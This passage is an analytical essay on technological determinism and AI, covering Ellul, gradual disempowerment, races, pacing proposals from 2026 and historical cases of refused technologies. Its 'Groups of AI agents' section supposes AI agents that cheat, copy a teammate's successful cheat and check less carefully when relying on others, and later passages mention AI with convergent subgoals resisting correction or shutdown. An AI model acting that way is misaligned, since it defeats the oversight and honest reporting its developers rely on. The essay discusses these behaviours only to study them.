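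This is much like Ellul's slot machine, which works with any coin of the right size. But Critch's process depends on how the companies interact, so changing the rules could alter the outcome even if changing the personnel could not. The process also clarifies the claim that a direction belongs to the whole. If the outcome stays the same when we replace the participants one at a time, attributing it to any one of them would be a mistake.

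*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, makes the related argument that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because these institutions need people. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, whereas one funded by oil revenue has less reason to care what they think. If AI did most of the work, many governments might be in the second position. Companies would need fewer employees, and AI systems would produce more of a society's news and stories. Each change could make the others harder to resist, without any machine rebelling or any government planning to harm its citizens.

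Ellul describes technique as indifferent to human ends but has trouble explaining why technical societies have brought so many people longer lives and better food. Kulveit and co-authors can explain both these benefits and why they might not last.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios are still largely technological determinism. In them, every feedback effect makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". In reality, people respond to what they think is happening. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise against it before it does. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a *social singularity*. The expectation of extremely powerful AI would cause it, so it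 could happen even if such AI never arrived.

Jedlička is right that a scenario should include the people who would object to it. Ellul leaves them out because, he says, he cannot forecast decisions that nobody has yet made. But objectors need a way to succeed. A general strike can stop nearly all production when people do nearly all the work, but it might stop only a tenth if machines did the rest. Kulveit and co-authors could therefore accept that people will object and still expect the objectors to fail, unless they act while employers and governments need them.

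People's reactions can also speed up a technology. Jedlička notes that the success of the Manhattan Project persuaded politicians to spend far more on military science. Taking society into account makes the future harder to predict, as Jedlička says, but it doesn't show that the bad outcomes are less likely.

### Groups of AI agents

Researchers can test whether a problem lies in AI agents or in their group by putting the same agents into different groups. If the agents behave safely in one group and dangerously in another, the way the group is arranged must be part of the explanation.

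People in groups often leave a problem for someone else to deal with, a tendency called *diffusion of responsibility*. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published an experiment in which people heard a stranger apparently having a seizure. Among those who thought that nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the stranger's voice cut out, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought that four others could hear it too. AI agents that expected their teammates to look for faults might likewise check less carefully themselves.

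Extra checkers can make a team less safe. Suppose that one agent working alone notices 90 per cent of serious faults, but in a team of three, each agent relies on the others and notices only 40 per cent. If they miss faults independently, the team notices $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78 per cent. Each agent would have to notice about 54 per cent for the team to match the single agent.

Developers could then try putting one agent in charge of safety. If the team detected more faults with the same underlying models, part of the problem must have been how the team divided its work.

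Cheating could also spread between agents. An agent might almost never cheat when working alone but often copy a teammate whose cheat succeeds.

An AI agent that sees another agent cheat might copy it because it has learned that cheating is rewarded, or because it imitates whatever it sees. Researchers could test which by letting the agent watch a supervisor reject the cheat. If the agent still cheated, imitation would be the better explanation, and penalties for cheating might do less good than hiding the cheating from other agents.

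The cheating would also spread further if more agents could see it. Suppose an agent has a 40 per cent chance of cheating after it sees a neighbour cheat. If three honest neighbours saw each agent that cheated, an average of 1.2 of them would cheat too, and cheating would tend to spread. If the agents were identical but only two honest neighbours saw each one that cheated, the average would be 0.8, and cheating would tend to die out.

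The cheating depends on the agents as well as the network, since an agent that never copied its neighbours would be safe in either network. But a developer who tested these agents one at a time would find that they rarely cheated, and could easily approve them for work in large groups.

In both examples the agents do something wrong, by cheating or by neglecting a check. But a group could do harm even if every agent served its own user faithfully.

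Alexander's fish farms show how this could happen without any misbehaviour. Suppose each of the thousand farmers hires a perfectly loyal AI manager. Each month, a filter costs $300 and prevents $1,000 of damage across the lake, but only $1 of that damage would fall on the farmer who pays for the filter. A loyal manager therefore switches the filter off, which leaves its farmer $299 better off. When all thousand managers do the same, every farmer loses the $700 a month they could have earned with clean water. A single manager working for all the farmers would compare $300 with $1,000 and leave every filter on.

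So aligned agents could form a harmful system, if "aligned" means that each does what is best for its own user. The managers have no hidden goals and make no mistakes, and replacing any of them with an equally loyal one would change nothing. Better alignment of this kind could even make matters worse, since a careless manager might leave the filter on.

The result would be different if the farmers cared about one another and their managers took this into account, or if the managers could negotiate a binding agreement. AI managers might be better at this than people, because they could monitor a thousand filters continuously. A single shared manager would also solve the problem, but if its goals were slightly wrong, no other manager on the lake could limit the damage.

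## Can technical development be refused or slowed?

The fish farmers could save their lake by agreeing to keep their filters on, provided that they all kept the agreement. Some writers think no agreement could hold back a technology as useful as AI, because its arrival is inevitable. That word can cover three different claims:

- *Existence.* People will build the technology sooner or later.
- *Timing.* They will build it at roughly a certain date.
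- *Form.* It will take one particular form.

Someone can believe that a technology is inevitable without believing that its timing or form is. Any society that could generate electricity would probably have used it for lighting, but nothing about electricity required European homes to have 230 volts and American homes 120. A ban that lasted thirty years would disprove a claim about when a technology would be developed, but not the claim that it would be developed eventually.

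| Argument | Existence | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul's autonomous technique | Needed for technique as a whole, not for each invention | Not needed | Needed, because the most efficient method wins |
| Winner's reverse adaptation | Not needed | Not needed | Needed only once other things depend on a system |
| AI races | Needed, because rivals must be able to build what one developer gives up | Needed, because a distant rival is no threat | Not needed |
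| Convergent subgoals | Assumed, not argued for | Not needed | Needed in part, because the AI must be an agent |

The race argument depends heavily on timing, while the instrumental convergence argument depends more on what kind of AI people build, since it would not apply if they built only tools that pursued no goals.

### The case that the future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, make all three claims. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley and will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

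Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Once the necessary parts exist, they argue, somebody soon combines them. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Societies with no contact also arrived at similar methods. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farms, street grids, tax officials and a standing army, much as in Spain.

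Barnett and colleagues expect refusal to work only when a technology has a good substitute. Americans could largely stop building nuclear power stations because they had coal and gas. Nothing else could do what nuclear weapons do, so many countries built them. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues don't count human cloning as a counterexample because it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little.

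They argue that AI that does whole jobs will be far more competitive in the long run than AI tools that help workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a company could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

Ellul would have recognised most of this, but Mechanize welcomes the outcome he feared. Barnett and colleagues look forward to longer lives and to people being able to adjust their own emotions with precision. In his last chapter, Ellul describes a similar remaking of human beings as the point at which they become the object of technique. He also summarises predictions about the year 2000 that a French weekly collected in 1960 from American and Soviet scientists, including Nobel Prize winners. They expected trips to the Moon to be commonplace, all food to be synthetic, and machines to send knowledge straight into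 the nervous system, none of which had happened by 2000.

### Predestination and its critics

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, a co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, compares the Mechanize essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts, although the Maya built long paved roads. This is good evidence against the claim that people soon build whatever they can, but weaker evidence about AI, because these peoples had no competing neighbours with carts.

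Drago also notices that Barnett and colleagues weaken their claim, writing first that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and later only that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago thinks the later version is impossible to test, because whenever people give up a technology, a determinist can say that its advantages were not overwhelming. The criticism is fair if people judge the advantages afterwards. To avoid it, someone could ask engineers and generals to rate the advantages of possible technologies now, and check in thirty years which of the highly rated ones nobody had built.

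Solar and wind power are a better test of the claim about form. For decades they cost far more than coal, and governments subsidised them because of the damage coal was doing. Manufacturers learned to make the equipment cheaply, and solar and wind now compete on price. Drago overstates the result by putting renewables at close to half of electricity production, since their share worldwide was about a third in 2024. But the example is still a problem for Ellul's automatism. If the cheapest method depends on which method people have spent money improving, today's costs can't show which method had to win.

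Drago adds that people who really believed their cause was inevitable would not need to work for it, yet the Mechanize essay ends by advertising for software engineers. This objection is less convincing, because someone can believe that a technology will come eventually and still want it sooner. But if engineers can bring full automation forward, other people can presumably delay it, so its timing is open even if its arrival is inevitable. Timing matters because a gradual transition can do less harm than a sudden one.

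The determinist argument also assumes that people's ability to coordinate is fixed. Competition forces everyone down the same path only while competitors can't make and enforce agreements. Courts, treaties and inspections are inventions too, and people have improved them a good deal since 1519.

### What Ellul thought could change the course

In the foreword to the American edition of his book, Ellul named three events that would prove his forecast wrong:

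1. A general war might destroy so much that no technical society survived it.
2. Enough people might become aware of the threat to their personal and spiritual lives, and decide to assert their freedom by upsetting the course of events.
3. God might intervene.

People could sensibly set out to do only one of these. Ellul doesn't list a treaty, a wiser government or a better machine. He wanted resistance to begin with individuals, and in *Anarchy and Christianity* (1988) he extended conscientious objection from military service to all the obligations society imposes.

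Ellul's bleak tone was partly deliberate, because he believed that people act only when their situation looks desperate. He hoped his readers would prove him wrong. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize make a similar forecast, but they use it to tell engineers that they may as well join in.

### Refusal, delay or lack of demand

When Congress debated the American supersonic airliner in 1971, its supporters warned that Britain, France and the Soviet Union would take the market. Prototypes of Concorde and its Soviet counterpart had already flown. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and the possible damage to the atmosphere, and the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end the funding. Congress refused to race rivals who were ahead, but the vote was close and could have gone the other way.

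Congress gave up little by refusing the aircraft, however. Only two airlines ever bought Concorde, which stopped flying in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has carried paying passengers since. Boeing could have continued with its own money and did not. So the refusal was real, but it lasted because demand was weak. The case also shows how claims about existence and form can differ. People did build supersonic airliners, but these did not become the normal form of air travel, although many experts had expected them to.

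Biological weapons are a harder test because the rivalry was military. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union signed a convention banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which was possible because the convention provided for no inspections. The United States did not restart its own. It had nuclear weapons, which fits Mechanize's point about substitutes, and it did not learn the scale of the Soviet programme until defectors described it around 1990. The American refusal was real, but it was partly because the United States didn't know what its rival was doing.

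Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and Barnett and colleagues call them the true test. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many more could have built them. South Africa dismantled the six it had made. Some of the countries that held back, such as Japan and West Germany, relied on American protection instead. Many countries have therefore gone without nuclear weapons despite the enormous advantage they offer, but this restraint didn't stop the weapons from existing.

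Refusing a technology is harder when more actors could build it, because all of them have to refuse. Suppose that ten countries could build something and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that none has built it after ten years is less than 1 per cent. With only one such country, it is about 60 per cent. An agreement helps by making the decisions depend on one another, so that each country's restraint gives the others a reason to hold back. How much the number of builders matters depends on the technology. Nine nuclear states are less dangerous than twenty-five, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be as bad as several.

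Biologists have voluntarily delayed a technology. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Scientists largely complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, which included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The pause probably delayed the technique only a little, but it changed how the work was done, with the strictest rules applying to the most dangerous experiments.

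### Trends that people keep going

American missiles of the late 1950s could miss by more than a mile, while those of the 1980s usually landed within a few hundred feet. MacKenzie argues in *Inventing Accuracy* that this improvement depended on particular pressures and political decisions, and was not a natural or inevitable consequence of technological change. A country needs very accurate missiles to destroy an enemy's missile silos, but not to threaten its cities, so funding for accuracy depended on which the planners wanted to do. Airlines used closely related navigation equipment, but an error of about a mile for each hour of flight was good enough for them, so their suppliers worked on cost and reliability instead.

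Beliefs about a trend can also help keep it going. A review in Books & Culture describes MacKenzie's finding that the laser gyroscope, a device that senses an aircraft's rotation, came to dominate largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy. If every manufacturer expects its rivals to switch to lasers, each will put its research money into lasers. The older mechanical gyroscopes then stop improving, which seems to confirm that lasers were better all along.

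The Mechanize essay could have this effect if it persuaded enough engineers to give up on AI tools. But confidence alone would not have won lasers the market. They had to work, and airlines had to want the finished product.

In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie draws a clearer test of the claim about form from David Noble's history of machine tools. Metal-cutting tools could be automated in two ways. With record-playback, the machine recorded the movements while a skilled machinist made one part, then repeated them. With numerical control, programmers in an office wrote the instructions. An engineer who had worked on both explained that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speed and output, while numerical control gave that power to management. Noble argues that this was one reason numerical control won out.

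The example shows how the idea of automatism can hide a choice. Numerical control may have been more efficient for managers who wanted to depend less on skilled workers, but that is only one standard of efficiency, and numerical control did not fully meet it. Managers still needed experienced machinists, because drills wander, cutters wear down and castings bend when clamped. Technical advantages also contributed to its adoption, since numerical control could make complicated aircraft parts that would have been very hard to cut by hand.

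MacKenzie admits that such choices can be hard to find. People can defend their design decisions as technically necessary, and after a few decades nobody may remember the alternatives. A historian who finds only one workable design can't be sure there were no others, so this kind of evidence can hardly ever prove a claim about form, although it can disprove one.

### Slowing AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives. Pacing therefore challenges the claim about when such AI will arrive, while accepting that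 it will exist.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

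At the end of November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But in the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

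Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much smaller figure. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If the new AI model would have made researchers 6 per cent faster, they lose about two and a half days of progress by working without it for 42 days, and the delayed model can use whatever they discover in that time.

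A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that waiting 60 days each time would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and waiting 14 days would delay it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because researchers using an older model take longer to produce the next one, and then have to wait again. Even 126 days is well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. These estimates all come from one model of how AI research speeds up, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

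In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because rivals might not, yet it chose to delay in November. If the delay slows progress by only the estimated two to three days, it is weak evidence against the race argument, because a company in a race could accept so small a setback. The estimate also doesn't measure the whole benefit of the delay. Six more weeks of security work could make the next model much harder to steal, even if the delay didn't change when that model arrived.

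Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Anthropic has suggested one. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company cited the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, which shows that rivals can give up a weapon they already have. But both kept other missiles that could hit the same targets, and the treaty ended in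 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

### Refusing particular uses

Governments can also allow a technology and refuse some of its uses. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on student use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. A European Union ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of people into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

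These bans test Ellul's claim that nobody can separate the good techniques from the bad, but they don't bear on claims about whether or when people will build powerful AI. It is too early to know the outcome. If Europeans keep ordinary photo editing and the nudification apps largely disappear, Ellul was wrong in this case. He was closer to the truth if the apps survive because anyone can adapt a freely available image model to do the same thing.

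The two bans may fare differently. Few legitimate businesses would lose a competitive advantage without nudification apps, so the main difficulty is catching people who break the law. A pupil who doesn't use AI might fall behind one who does, or might learn more by doing the work unaided. If parents believe their children are falling behind, competition for university places will put pressure on the ban, whether or not AI helps pupils learn.

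### Matching remedies to dangers

The natural remedy for a race is an agreement, but the kind needed depends on the enmity between the competitors. In the earlier example of two companies, inspectors could be enough at an enmity of 0.3, where each company only needs to trust the other. At an enmity of 0.5, the agreement would also need a penalty for going fast. A penalty above 0.05 would keep two careful companies careful, but it would have to exceed 0.20 to make care the better choice against a rival that was already going fast. Preventing a race therefore takes a smaller penalty than stopping one.

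An agreement to slow AI development would not remove a capable machine's convergent subgoals. The remedy for those is to build AI whose goals leave it willing to be corrected or switched off, or to build tools without goals of their own. A single careful developer could attempt this without anyone else's consent, but other developers might not follow, and one badly designed machine could be enough for a disaster. An agreement is therefore needed to spread safer designs, and developers need to use the extra time it gives them to work on those designs.

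Ellul's followers might prefer to take systems apart or do without them. Anyone can start doing without them today, but a country that gave up AI by itself could lose ground to its rivals, like a weaver who refuses the power loom. So large-scale refusal would also need an agreement, unless the people refusing were willing to be poorer. Ellul would probably have thought refusal was worth the loss of wealth.

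### Using technique to control technique

Ellul doubted that inspections or better-designed machines could help, because he considered them techniques too. His last chapter discusses two ways technicians hoped to regain control. Some wanted to place new instruments between people and their technical surroundings, including machines that correct their own errors. Ellul called these "techniques of the second degree, and nothing more". Others wanted to give technique a purpose by calculating what human beings need. He objected that such a calculation must leave out whatever can't be measured, so people would adopt goals that suited their means.

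This second objection applies closely to AI alignment. Like dog breeders, developers who train a model on people's ratings of its answers can select only for what the ratings capture. Alignment researchers also worry about what the ratings miss, but they usually treat it as a problem to solve with better methods, which is the response Ellul expected. Zimmerman (2026), an investor writing against Ellul, argues that people keep control of their fate because they can always build new technology. Ellul would have seen this reliance on new technology as the problem.

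But a technique can limit other techniques. A train's brakes are as technical as its engine, but they limit it as long as somebody can use them to stop the train. The missile inspectors of 1987 relied on measurements, schedules and trained staff, and the two governments used these methods to destroy some of their most advanced weapons. If every organised and effective method counts as technique, the objection also rules out Ellul's own remedy. A large movement of objectors would need organisation too, and nobody could safely dismantle a city's water supply without engineers.

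Ellul's doubt is harder to answer in a more modest form, which is that a remedy may strengthen what it was meant to restrain. Safer AI is easier to sell, and a company that sells more can afford to train larger models. Amodei concedes something close to this in the November essay, where he writes that leading gives Anthropic a stronger pull on other companies towards safer practices but also accelerates the field. An inspectorate could also come to depend on the industry it inspects, as Winner found that regulators often do. Whether a remedy slows development therefore depends on who can apply it and whether they would lose their jobs or income by doing so.
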